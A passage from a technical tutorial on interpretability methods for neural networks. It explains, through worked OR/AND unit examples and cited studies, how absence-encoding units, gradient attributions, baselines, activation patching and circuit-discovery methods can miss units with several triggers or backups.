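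Samples from both ends of the range may still miss part of what a unit does. Gerstner and Schütze studied a neuron in the last layer of the language model OLMo-7B whose output weights affect the word "again". Its strong positive activations were often on punctuation before words such as "meanwhile" or "instead", where it made "again" less likely. Its strongest negative activations had no obvious connection to "again". But it had weaker negative activations on words such as "once", after which "again" is a plausible continuation, and there it made "again" more likely. In these cases the gate was slightly below zero and b was positive, as in the third row of the table. These activations lie between the extremes, so finding them takes samples from several bands on both sides of zero. The neuron is one of six case studies, all of neurons in the model's last layers that Gerstner and Schütze expected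 to be interpretable, so the example doesn't show how common such roles are.

### Units that are active because something is missing

All the triggers so far have been things present in the input. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study image networks in which the absence of something raises a neuron's activation. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept for a particular input if adding the concept to that input lowers the neuron's activation.

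Such a neuron needs a negative weight on the concept and some source of positive input for the concept to cancel. With chess as the positive source and Portuguese as the concept, ReLU(x − y) computes "chess AND NOT Portuguese":

| x (chess) | y (Portuguese) | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The top examples of this unit are chess texts in languages other than Portuguese. Because 99% of the chess texts in the dataset are in other languages anyway, the list looks exactly like that of a plain chess detector. The description "chess" is wrong on only 10 of the 100,000 texts. Attribution on the top examples doesn't help, because they have no Portuguese words to score and all the attribution goes to chess. Sampling the zero band would turn up some Portuguese texts, but they would be mixed with texts about everything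 else, all at the same activation of zero and separated only by their pre-activations.

A unit's positive contribution can also come from its bias. The unit ReLU(1 − y) is active on every text that is not in Portuguese, which is 99% of them. These texts have nothing else in common, so a list of them would be useless. When a unit is active almost all the time, it may be easier to describe what turns it off.

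Hesse and colleagues propose two changes to standard methods. One is non-target attribution, which computes a unit's attributions on inputs it is not supposed to detect. For the output "Irish setter", they would also use pictures of other dogs and look for parts with negative scores. For the unit ReLU(x − y), they would use Portuguese texts. On these texts one has to attribute the pre-activation, because the gradient of ReLU is zero for negative inputs.

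The other change is to minimise the pre-activation instead of maximising the activation. This can mean optimising an artificial image or searching a dataset for the image patches with the lowest values. In the table above, the lowest value is −1, on Portuguese texts that are not about chess.

They first tested both methods on small networks whose workings they knew. One, built by hand from a model of motion vision in flies, had an output that subtracted leftward from rightward motion. Standard attribution and the most activating patch showed only the rightward motion, while the modified methods also showed that leftward motion suppresses the output. They trained another network to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. The standard methods attributed the "no green" output to the red and blue pixels, while the modified ones identified the green pixel as what turned that output off.

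The test on full-sized image classifiers used the 100 images that most activated each channel in the last layer before classification. Hesse and colleagues pasted a small square patch into a random corner of each image and measured the average activation again:

| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| One of the most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
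| One of the least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

A patch from the bottom of the range removed most of the activation, even though the rest of the image still contained whatever had made the channel so active. A random patch had very little effect, so damage to the image doesn't explain the drop. Patches showing the concepts that Mu and Andreas's formulas negate reduced the activation no more than random patches did. In those formulas, "NOT water" means that a unit's active regions don't overlap with water in the dataset, which can be true even if water has no effect on the unit.

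By this test, 2,036 of the 2,048 channels in ResNet-50 encode some absence. Such a high count is not very surprising, because the definition includes any decrease, however small, and most channels probably have some negative incoming weights. The suppressing patches are more informative. One channel that is important for recognising Border collies responded to parts of that breed, and patches of Leonbergers, another breed, suppressed it. The researchers illustrated three channels in this way, choosing three of the eight lowest patches for each. For two of these channels, the full set of eight contained several different concepts, so a unit can have several unrelated suppressors just as it can have several triggers.

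How much the suppression affects the network's answers is less clear. Hesse and colleagues took images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly and pasted in eight of the patches that least activate each image's most important channel. The answer changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But the pasted patches can also add evidence for another class, as a patch of a Leonberger does for "Leonberger". When the patches were allowed only to lower activations, the answer changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Suppression alone therefore has a measurable effect, but most of the 84% came from what the patches added.

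Failing to notice that a network encodes the absence of a feature can still have practical consequences. In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on pictures of skin lesions in which all the benign lesions, and none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch beside them. A standard correction penalises the network for using the patch as evidence for "benign". With this correction, the network classified only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch correctly, apparently because it treated the lack of a patch as evidence for "malignant". Penalising that as well raised the figure to 43%.

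Negative attributions are noisy. In ResNet-50, images that contained a channel's least activating patches had an average negative attribution of 178, but random images had 112. A negative score is therefore a reason to test a suspected suppressor by inserting it, not proof that one exists. Computing attributions for every unit on every kind of input also takes too much computation for large networks, so Hesse and colleagues suggest finding the least activating patches first and computing attributions only on the images they come from. Their experiments cover only image classifiers. A gated neuron's lowest activation may be a strong response in the negative direction, so finding what switches the neuron off means looking for inputs that push the gate far below zero.

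Minimisation is also limited in the same way as reading the top examples, because it finds only an extreme. Either condition alone turns off the ReLU inside the OR unit, 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). Its pre-activation is 0 on texts that meet one condition and −1 on the 10 texts that meet both, so the ten lowest texts are again the Portuguese texts about chess. Samples from the bands above the minimum are needed to see that each condition works alone.

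## Tracing an activation to parts of the input with gradients

Reading samples from every activation band shows which inputs activate a unit, but not which part of each input is responsible. A text that activates the "chess or Portuguese" unit may be several hundred words long, and perhaps only a few of them matter. Testing each word by removing it takes a separate run of the network per word. Gradient methods need much less computation, because a single backward pass gives the gradient of the activation with respect to every part of the input.

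### The plain gradient and gradient times input

Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(3x + 2y), where x represents chess and y represents Portuguese. Whenever the neuron is on, its gradient is 3 for x and 2 for y. These gradients measure sensitivity rather than contribution. On an English text about chess, the gradient for y is still 2 because adding Portuguese would raise the activation, even though Portuguese contributed nothing to it.

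Gradient times input corrects for this by multiplying each gradient by the value of the part:

score of part i = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Here F is the unit's activation. The English chess text now scores 3 for chess and 0 for Portuguese. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, so in practice a token's score is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its gradient.

Multiplying the gradient by the input also hides anything that would suppress the unit but is absent from the text. For the "chess and not Portuguese" unit, ReLU(x − y), the gradient with respect to y on an English chess text is −1, but the product is 0 because y is 0.

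### Saturation

The OR unit, 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), is saturated on a Portuguese text about chess, where x and y are both 1. The number inside its ReLU is −1, so a small change to x or y leaves the activation at 1. Both gradients are therefore 0, and so are both products of gradient and input. Anyone who relied on these scores would conclude that neither condition mattered. In a long text, the words about chess would get the same score as words with no effect.

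*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) explains saturation using a network that behaves like this OR unit. It also points out that setting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so removing one part at a time fails in the same way.

Some disjunctive units don't saturate. The neuron ReLU(x + y) has no upper limit, and on a Portuguese text about chess, gradient times input correctly assigns 1 to each condition. But such a neuron may take its input from something that does saturate, such as an attention weight, which cannot exceed 1.

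It is unclear how often saturation matters in practice. Shrikumar and colleagues compared methods on a classifier of handwritten digits by erasing the pixels each method scored as most important for telling one digit from another. Integrated gradients, which can handle saturation, did about as well as gradient times input. They took this as a sign that saturation is uncommon on that dataset. This is weak evidence about hidden units with several triggers, which may have little in common with a digit classifier's outputs.

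### Integrated gradients

The gradient is zero at the OR unit's current input, but not everywhere between "neither condition" and "both conditions". Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed adding up the gradients along the way:

1. Choose a baseline input x′ that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image.
2. Move in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, changing every part in proportion.
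3. Compute the gradient at many points along the line and take the average.
4. Multiply each part's average gradient by how far that part moved.

As a formula, with α running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, this is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the OR unit with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), both conditions equal α at each point on the line. The number inside the ReLU is 1 − 2α, which is positive for the first half of the line and negative for the second. The gradient with respect to each condition is 1 up to the halfway point and 0 after it, so the average gradient is 0.5. Each condition changes by 1 from baseline to input, so each gets a score of 0.5.

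The exact scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. This provides a check on the computed scores, which are approximate because a computer evaluates the gradient at a limited number of points. With 10 evenly spaced points ending at the input, the OR unit's scores are 0.4 each. They total 0.8 instead of 1, so 10 points are too few. With 100 points, the scores are 0.49 each. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation model.

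Integrated gradients fix saturation, but they give each condition a score of 0.5 in all three small units, whether the condition is sufficient, necessary or contributes half of the activation. For the AND unit, ReLU(x + y − 1), the gradient is 0 up to the halfway point and 1 after it, so the average is 0.5. For the averaging unit, the gradient is 0.5 throughout.

Switching to another method that satisfies completeness and symmetry would not help, because it would also give x and y scores of 0.5 each for all three units. Each unit goes from 0 to 1, so completeness requires the scores to add up to 1. Swapping x and y does not change any unit's output, and symmetry, as Sundararajan and colleagues define it, requires such interchangeable inputs to get equal scores when their values are equal.

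They also argued that integrated gradients are the only method in a certain family to treat interchangeable inputs this way. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give other sets of requirements that uniquely identify the method. These proofs concern how to divide the total fairly, so they don't make the scores more informative about whether the unit needed both conditions.

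### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, also compares the input with a baseline, which they call a reference. Instead of averaging gradients along a line, it uses the overall change at each step of the computation. For the OR unit, it works like this:

1. Between the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the number inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1, a change of −2. Each condition contributes −1 to this.
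2. The ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. Dividing this by −2 gives a multiplier of 0.5, which replaces the ReLU's gradient of zero.
3. Each condition therefore contributes −0.5 to the ReLU's output. The unit subtracts that output from 1, so each condition gets a score of 0.5.

This version of DeepLIFT takes one backward pass instead of dozens, after the network has processed both the input and the reference. However, its scores can depend on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. For example, ReLU(x − y − 1) and ReLU(ReLU(x − 1) − y) are equal whenever x and y are not negative. At x = 3 and y = 1, both are 1. With a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives x and y scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first formula, but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a serious weakness of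 DeepLIFT, since two training runs could produce networks that compute the same function in different ways. It may matter less to someone who wants to know how a unit does its computation.

DeepLIFT has a second rule for nonlinearities, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. This is useful for units that respond only when two things are present at once. One example is a unit that outputs the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients attribute the whole output to the 1, because raising the 3 further would change nothing. RevealCancel attributes 0.5 to each input.

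Shrikumar and colleagues tested this on artificial DNA sequences, into which they inserted copies of two short patterns, GATA1 and TAL1. They trained a network with one output for each pattern and another for the presence of both. For the "both" output, integrated gradients and gradient times input sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern a score of zero or less, although the output depended on it. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this, but using it in every layer added noise, so they kept the simpler rule in the convolutional layers.

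### Relevance propagation and RelP

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the activation to be explained, dividing it among the inputs of each layer in turn. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) do this with an ordinary backward pass by "freezing" the nonlinear parts of a language model. For example, SiLU(a) = a · σ(a), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). RelP computes σ(a) for the actual input and then treats it as a constant. It also freezes the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the divisor that rescales each layer's input. Where the network multiplies two quantities, RelP halves the gradient for each.

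The gated neuron SiLU(a) × b illustrates these rules. With a = 3 and b = 2, its activation is 5.7. Gradient times input gives 6.5 to a and 5.7 to b, which total more than twice the activation. Treating σ(a) as a constant lowers the score of a to 5.7. Halving both scores then gives 2.86 each, and these sum to the activation.

Freezing does not correct the attributions for the saturated OR unit. ReLU multiplies its input by 1 if the input is positive and by 0 otherwise. At (1, 1), the frozen factor is 0, so both conditions get 0, as they do with the plain gradient. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier version of the DeepLIFT paper, showed more generally that relevance propagation reduces to gradient times input if all the activation functions are piecewise linear, like ReLU.

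With a smooth function, the freezing in RelP helps a little when saturation is mild, but not when it is deep. If SiLU replaces the ReLU in the OR unit, the frozen factor at (1, 1) is σ(−1), and each condition gets 0.27, compared with only 0.07 from gradient times input. But if the SiLU's input is −10 instead of −1, the factor is about 0.00005, and the conditions again get almost no credit.

RelP is still attractive because it needs only one backward pass. Integrated gradients took ten backward passes in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where RelP produced the small agreement circuits. Because RelP freezes attention, it gives a word no score for making the model attend to another word.

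### What changes with the baseline

A score from integrated gradients or DeepLIFT explains a difference between two inputs, so changing the baseline can change the score. Suppose the baseline for a Portuguese chess text is an English chess text, (1, 0), instead of (0, 0). Only y changes, which takes the number inside the OR unit's ReLU from 0 to −1. The gradient for y is 0 along the way, so Portuguese gets a score of 0, compared with 0.5 for the (0, 0) baseline. Chess also gets 0 because it doesn't change.

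Both results are correct. Portuguese is half of the explanation for why the unit is on when the comparison text meets neither condition, but it makes no difference when the comparison is an English chess text, which already turns the unit on. Reporting either number without its comparison text would be a mistake.

Dependence on the baseline is a separate problem from saturation. The plain gradient fails on the OR unit even though it has no baseline. Integrated gradients can be exact and still give 0 or 0.5 depending on the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that gradient times input has an implicit baseline of zero, since it estimates the effect of moving every part to zero.

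They suggest choosing a reference by deciding what to measure differences against, and using several if necessary. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues replaced each token with a list of zeros. They acknowledge that this is not a valid input, though it worked well for them. How the unit behaves on such unrealistic inputs depends partly on the network's training data.

Using several baselines can also be informative. The table gives the scores of x and y, in that order, for a Portuguese chess text:

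| Method | OR unit | AND unit | Averaging unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| RelP | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT from (0, 0) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.5 |

The baseline (1, 0) separates the three units because it isolates the effect of adding Portuguese when chess is present. Choosing that baseline requires knowing that chess is one of the conditions, which is often what the researcher is trying to find out.

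The plain gradient also distinguishes the units in this table. But in a real network, a pair of zero gradients could mean that either condition is enough, or that both are irrelevant and something else activated the unit.

### When either condition would do

Even with saturation repaired and a sensible baseline, an attribution gives only one number per part of the input. Two separate numbers cannot express that either chess or Portuguese would have been enough without the other, because that is a statement about combinations. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses.

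In the DNA experiment, a sequence could include up to three copies of a pattern, any of which was enough for the network to detect the pattern. RevealCancel divided the credit among the copies, so the same copy got a lower score when there were others, even though it would have been sufficient by itself.

A gradient explanation of a channel's largest value in an image can miss all but one of the triggers present. That value comes from a single position, so the gradient flows back only through that position. In a photograph of a dog on a snowy field, for example, the channel that responded strongly to snow and more weakly to dogs will probably have its largest value on the snow. The dog then gets no score, apart from any effect it has on the channel at that position, even if it would have activated the channel on its own. Computing a separate attribution for each strongly active position avoids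 this.

A common remedy for saturation makes things worse here. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend attributing the value that enters a final nonlinearity instead of the value that leaves it, so that a flat region does not dilute the scores. The OR unit's ReLU receives 1 − x − y and the AND unit's receives x + y − 1, which is the same sum with the opposite sign. Attribution therefore gives both conditions equal scores of size 1 for both units. The remedy leaves out the computation after that sum, which makes one unit an OR and the other an AND.

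This problem matters less if the triggers rarely occur together. In the example dataset of 100,000 texts, all but 10 of the texts that activate the OR unit meet only one condition, and integrated gradients from (0, 0) give that condition the full score of 1. Comparing attributions across many texts would therefore reveal both triggers. This comparison works less well for triggers that usually appear together, such as snow and skis in photographs.

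### How well gradients agree with ablation

The main argument for gradients is that they can produce a shortlist for direct tests to check. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied this approach in *AtP* for finding the components that most affect a language model's output. The direct test is activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another prompt. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. The gradient estimate, again the difference in activation times the gradient, covers all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass.

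Kramár and colleagues found that, in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, ranking components by gradient and then patching the top ones identified the most important components with less compute than any alternative they tried. Patching rules out components that the gradient overrates, but it catches those that the gradient ranks too low only if someone tests far down the list.

They identified two ways gradients can miss important components. One is saturation, mainly in attention weights. Recomputing these weights exactly, and using gradients only for the rest of the network, takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The other is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by only 11%, the estimated total is almost 0. To correct for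 this, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking a different layer each time. For neurons tested on many prompts, they recommend the uncorrected gradient, since such cancellations tend to vary from prompt to prompt.

Patching random groups of the components left off the gradient-based shortlist tests whether any of them has a large effect. It also gives an upper limit on the effect of any one component that was left off.

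Ordinary gradient estimates agree much less closely with patching for large components. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared estimates with patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. For the outputs of whole feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with patching was 0.006 for the ordinary gradient estimate and 0.956 for RelP. RelP improved on the ordinary estimate in all eight models they tested, mostly for layer outputs and for the running state that the layers add to.

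Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tried to predict when the gradient estimate will be wrong. The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line as the activation changes, so they added a term for curvature:

corrected estimate = gradient × δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation, and H contains the second derivatives of the output, which measure how the gradient changes. If the curvature term is large compared with the gradient term, the original estimate is suspect. In Pythia 410M, flagging components where this ratio was above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

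When one correction was not enough, they divided the change into several steps and corrected each. The table shows the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Recipient" is the task of working out who receives something.

| Model and task | Gradient | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, recipient | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
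| Llama 3.1 8B, recipient | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Pythia 410M, recipient | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia 410M, factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

The results omit integrated gradients for Llama because they would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task. The five-step method works about as well where both are feasible. But a single correction made one of the estimates much worse, and on factual recall no method produced estimates close to the true values. Errors of this size matter less when the estimates are used to shortlist components than when they are used to claim how much each component contributed.

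The curvature term also fails when the unit is deeply saturated. At (1, 1), the OR unit's activation is flat in every direction, so the gradient and curvature are both zero, and the corrected estimate predicts no change when both conditions disappear. Zhang and Wang's procedure would at least flag this case, because it treats an estimate of exactly zero as unreliable. Taking five steps from (1, 1) to (0, 0) gives an estimated drop of 0.8, close to the true drop of 1, because two of the steps start where the unit is no longer flat.

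All these experiments measured effects on the model's output. The same calculation applies to a hidden unit's activation, and the errors may be smaller for a unit in an early layer because fewer nonlinear operations separate it from the input, but none of the experiments tested hidden units.

Good agreement with patching also doesn't show that a method can find every trigger. Replacing chess with another subject in a Portuguese chess text leaves the OR unit at 1, and so does translating the text into English. The gradient correctly predicts no change in both cases. A benchmark that changes one thing at a time would therefore give the gradient a perfect score on this unit, even though the gradient assigns zero attribution to either of the conditions that activate it.

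## Removing and restoring parts of the input, singly and together

A more direct way to find out what drives a unit is to change the input, run the network again and record the new activation. We can remove parts from the full input or add them to a baseline. If the input is a Portuguese text about chess, we could remove chess by rewriting the text to be about gardening, and remove Portuguese by translating it into English. The baseline would then be an English text about gardening.

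The table gives the results for x (chess) in the three small units. Those for y (Portuguese) are the same.

| Quantity | OR unit | AND unit | Averaging unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop after removing x from (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rise after adding x to (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second difference | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Removing a part shows whether the unit needs it when everything else is present, and adding a part shows whether it is enough on its own. Someone who only removes parts one at a time will conclude that neither chess nor Portuguese matters to the OR unit. Only adding them one at a time leads to the same mistake about the AND unit.

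The Shapley value, from game theory, averages a part's contribution over every order of adding the parts. With two parts, chess comes first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value is the average of the first two rows. The Shapley value satisfies completeness and symmetry, so, like integrated gradients, it must be 0.5 for all three units.

The second difference subtracts those rows instead of averaging them:

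second difference = u(1,1) − u(1,0) − u(0,1) + u(0,0)

For the OR unit this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A negative value means that x makes less difference when y is present, and a positive value means that it makes more.

The second difference separates the three units in the table, but it doesn't identify disjunctive units in general. The neuron ReLU(x + y) gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, like the averaging unit, although either condition alone activates it. The "chess and not Portuguese" unit, ReLU(x − y), gives 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1, like the OR unit. Each of these units has a different set of four activations, so reporting all four is safer than reporting a single score.

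In a real text, the tester also has to decide what counts as a part. A text about chess may contain "bishop", "rook" and "checkmate", any of which might be enough to activate a chess unit. Removing one word at a time would then change nothing, even though the unit has only one trigger. Removing all the chess words would turn the unit off. No single word makes a text Portuguese, so a word-by-word test may miss that condition too.

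### Noising and denoising

The same tests work on upstream components, such as neurons and attention heads (components that move information between token positions). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. Both use a "clean" prompt that produces the behaviour of interest and a "corrupted" prompt that does not:

- Noising runs the clean prompt but gives one component its activation from the corrupted prompt. If the behaviour disappears, the component was necessary.
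- Denoising runs the corrupted prompt but gives one component its activation from the clean prompt. If the behaviour returns, the component was sufficient.

If a unit computes the OR of two components, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. For an AND, it is the other way round.

Denoising also makes late components look more self-sufficient than they are. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron reads both words and promotes "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary, but denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the result of everything before it.

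Either test can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. If the clean prompt is about Angela Merkel and the corrupted one about Joe Biden, patching finds components that distinguish the two, but not components that respond to political leaders in general.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the gap between noising and denoising is itself a second difference. The two "parts" are the component being tested and everything else that can carry the change in the prompt around it. If Y is the output and the labels in brackets give the state of the component and then of the rest,

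noising effect − denoising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted).

They ranked the attention heads of several language models by each effect and compared the rankings. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ by one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. For working out who receives something, it was 0.509 when the prompts differed more. In the larger GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15, so the choice of direction largely determined which heads looked important.

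This gap is nearly absent from some of the networks that researchers use to check their methods. In 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component on any input. A method that recovers the right components in such a network may still miss redundant ones in a trained model.

### OR gates in circuit discovery

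Automatic methods for finding circuits ran into this problem early. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, which tests the connections between components, called edges:

1. It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output.
2. At each component, it replaces the value arriving along one edge with a corrupted value.
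3. It measures how much further this moves the output from that of the full network.
4. If the change is below a threshold, it leaves the edge out for good. Otherwise it restores the edge.

GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. For this task, ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found.

In an appendix, Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC and two other methods on a toy transformer in which two attention heads each output 1 and the next layer computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), which acts as an OR gate. Removing an edge set its value to 0. Removing the first head's edge didn't change the output, so ACDC left it out. Removing the second as well changed the output to 0, so ACDC kept that one. It therefore found only one of the two inputs, and which one depended on the order of testing. A method that learns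 which components to keep also found only one, along with some irrelevant nodes. A method that ranks heads by gradient found neither, because the gate was saturated. Conmy and colleagues noted that the toy case has many easy fixes, but thought that explaining ordinary language models should come first.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, worked out what each method, removing or restoring inputs, recovers. Besides AND and OR gates, they defined an ADDER gate, in which each input contributes independently, as in ReLU(x + y).

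| Gate | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Every input | One input or none |
| OR | One input or none | Every input |
| ADDER | Every input | Every input |

With noising, methods that remove edges in sequence or learn which to keep find only one input to an OR gate. Gradient methods find none, because they score every edge with all the others in place. Most circuit discovery uses noising, so it tends to return incomplete OR gates. Such a circuit can still have near-perfect faithfulness, but its completeness score will be poor.

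Chen and colleagues therefore run both directions and compare the resulting circuits. They classify an edge as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and an ADDER gate if both do. In the gradient version, two backward passes, one at (1, 1) and one at (0, 0), are enough to separate the three small units. The OR unit has a gradient of 0 at (1, 1) and 1 at (0, 0), the AND unit has 1 and 0, and the averaging unit has 0.5 at both.

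They tested the approach on GPT-2 small with three tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuits damaged performance more than removing noising circuits of the same size, as one would expect if the combined circuits contained more complete OR gates. They were also more consistent. On the recipient task with 1,000 edges, the table shows how many more edges differed between two runs with noising alone than between two runs with the combined method:

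| Search method | Extra edges that differed |
|---|---|
| Gradient ranking | 4.7 |
| ACDC | 21.8 |
| Learned selection of edges | 89.6 |

The difference is small for gradient ranking because noising with gradients always misses every input of an OR gate, so little is left to vary.

When Chen and colleagues removed one edge of a supposed OR gate, the output barely changed. This is weak support for the labels, because an edge had to be unimportant under noising to get the OR label. The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it contains ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the method mislabels them as AND edges. Chen and colleagues keep the circuits equal in size to limit this mislabeling. Even so, ACDC found about as many OR edges as AND or ADDER edges, while the other two methods found far fewer OR edges, so these proportions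 are weak evidence of how common OR gates are in the model.

The OR gates on the recipient task almost always received inputs from components with the same function, such as several heads that continue a repeated pattern. These inputs look more like spare copies than unrelated triggers. But all the prompts had the same form, so a trigger such as Portuguese could not have appeared.

### Backups that stay quiet until something fails

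In the OR unit, both conditions are present and visible in the input. A network can also contain a backup component that does almost nothing until another component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of these backups as OR gates too, but note that they usually compensate only partially. In one earlier study, backups made up for about 70% of the loss, so a single ablation could still detect the other 30%.

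Other parts of a model can compensate more fully for what was removed. GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", partly because three attention heads copy the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that the model's score for the right name normally exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2.57, and that ablating all three heads lowers this margin by only 0.28. Eight backup heads make up most of the loss. Ablating the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

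Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup and a component that does nothing can give identical measurements when each component is tested in the intact network. They therefore remove a known group of components, retest all the others, and rank them by how much their effects have grown. Removing chess from the OR unit's input increases the effect of removing Portuguese from 0 to 1. For the AND unit, it reduces that effect from 1 to 0, because removing chess has already turned the unit off.

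The method takes two evaluations per head plus two shared ones, or 284 in total for 141 candidate heads. It ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing other groups of three heads that did similar damage instead lowered the figure to 40%, so the result depended on which heads were missing and not just on the disruption.

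Some false positives still ranked near the top. The average precision was 0.557, where 1 would mean that all eight backups came first. In tests on other groups of heads, the growth scores correlated only weakly with how much each head actually compensated (average rank correlation 0.123). The method also requires a known group to remove, so for a hidden unit, someone must already have found one trigger.

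Researchers can also remove a whole circuit and search for another. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this test in four models, using a gradient-based search. The best replacement circuits had a faithfulness near zero, which is evidence against a compact backup circuit. The paper acknowledges that the search could have missed a backup spread over many edges, or one that appears only with different data or a different objective.

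### When testing in both directions finds nothing

Adding parts one at a time reveals both triggers of the OR unit because each trigger is a single condition. Suppose instead that a unit computes (a AND b) OR (c AND d), where a is chess, b is Portuguese, c is cooking and d is rhyme. This unit is active on Portuguese texts about chess and on rhyming texts about cooking. The input is a rhyming Portuguese text about chess and cooking, so all four conditions hold.

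| Conditions present | Number of combinations | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 1 |
| Any three | 4 | 1 |
| a and b only, or c and d only | 2 | 1 |
| Any other two | 4 | 0 |
| Any one | 4 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a unit outputs 1 when conditions A and B both hold or C and D both hold, and 0 otherwise. All four conditions hold in the input, and none hold in the baseline. Removing any one condition from the input (noising) leaves one pair intact, so the unit stays at 1. Adding any one condition to the baseline (denoising) completes neither pair, so the unit stays at 0. The unit depends on all four conditions, but all eight single tests show no effect, so combining noising with denoising doesn't help. The Shapley value of each condition is 0.25, which shows that all four matter, but a unit that averages the four conditions gives the same values.

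Testing two conditions at a time shows which ones together form a trigger. Adding both a and b turns the unit on, and so does adding both c and d. Removing one condition from each trigger, such as a and c, turns it off.

Changing two conditions at a time is enough here because the unit has two triggers of two conditions each. If an input contains k separate triggers, removals change nothing until they break all k. If each trigger needs m conditions, additions change nothing until they complete a trigger. With three triggers of two conditions, removing any pair would have no effect, but adding some pairs would. With two triggers of three conditions, only removing pairs could have an effect.

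### How many tests it takes

With n parts that can each be present or absent, there are 2ⁿ combinations:

| Parts | Single removals | Removals of pairs | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |
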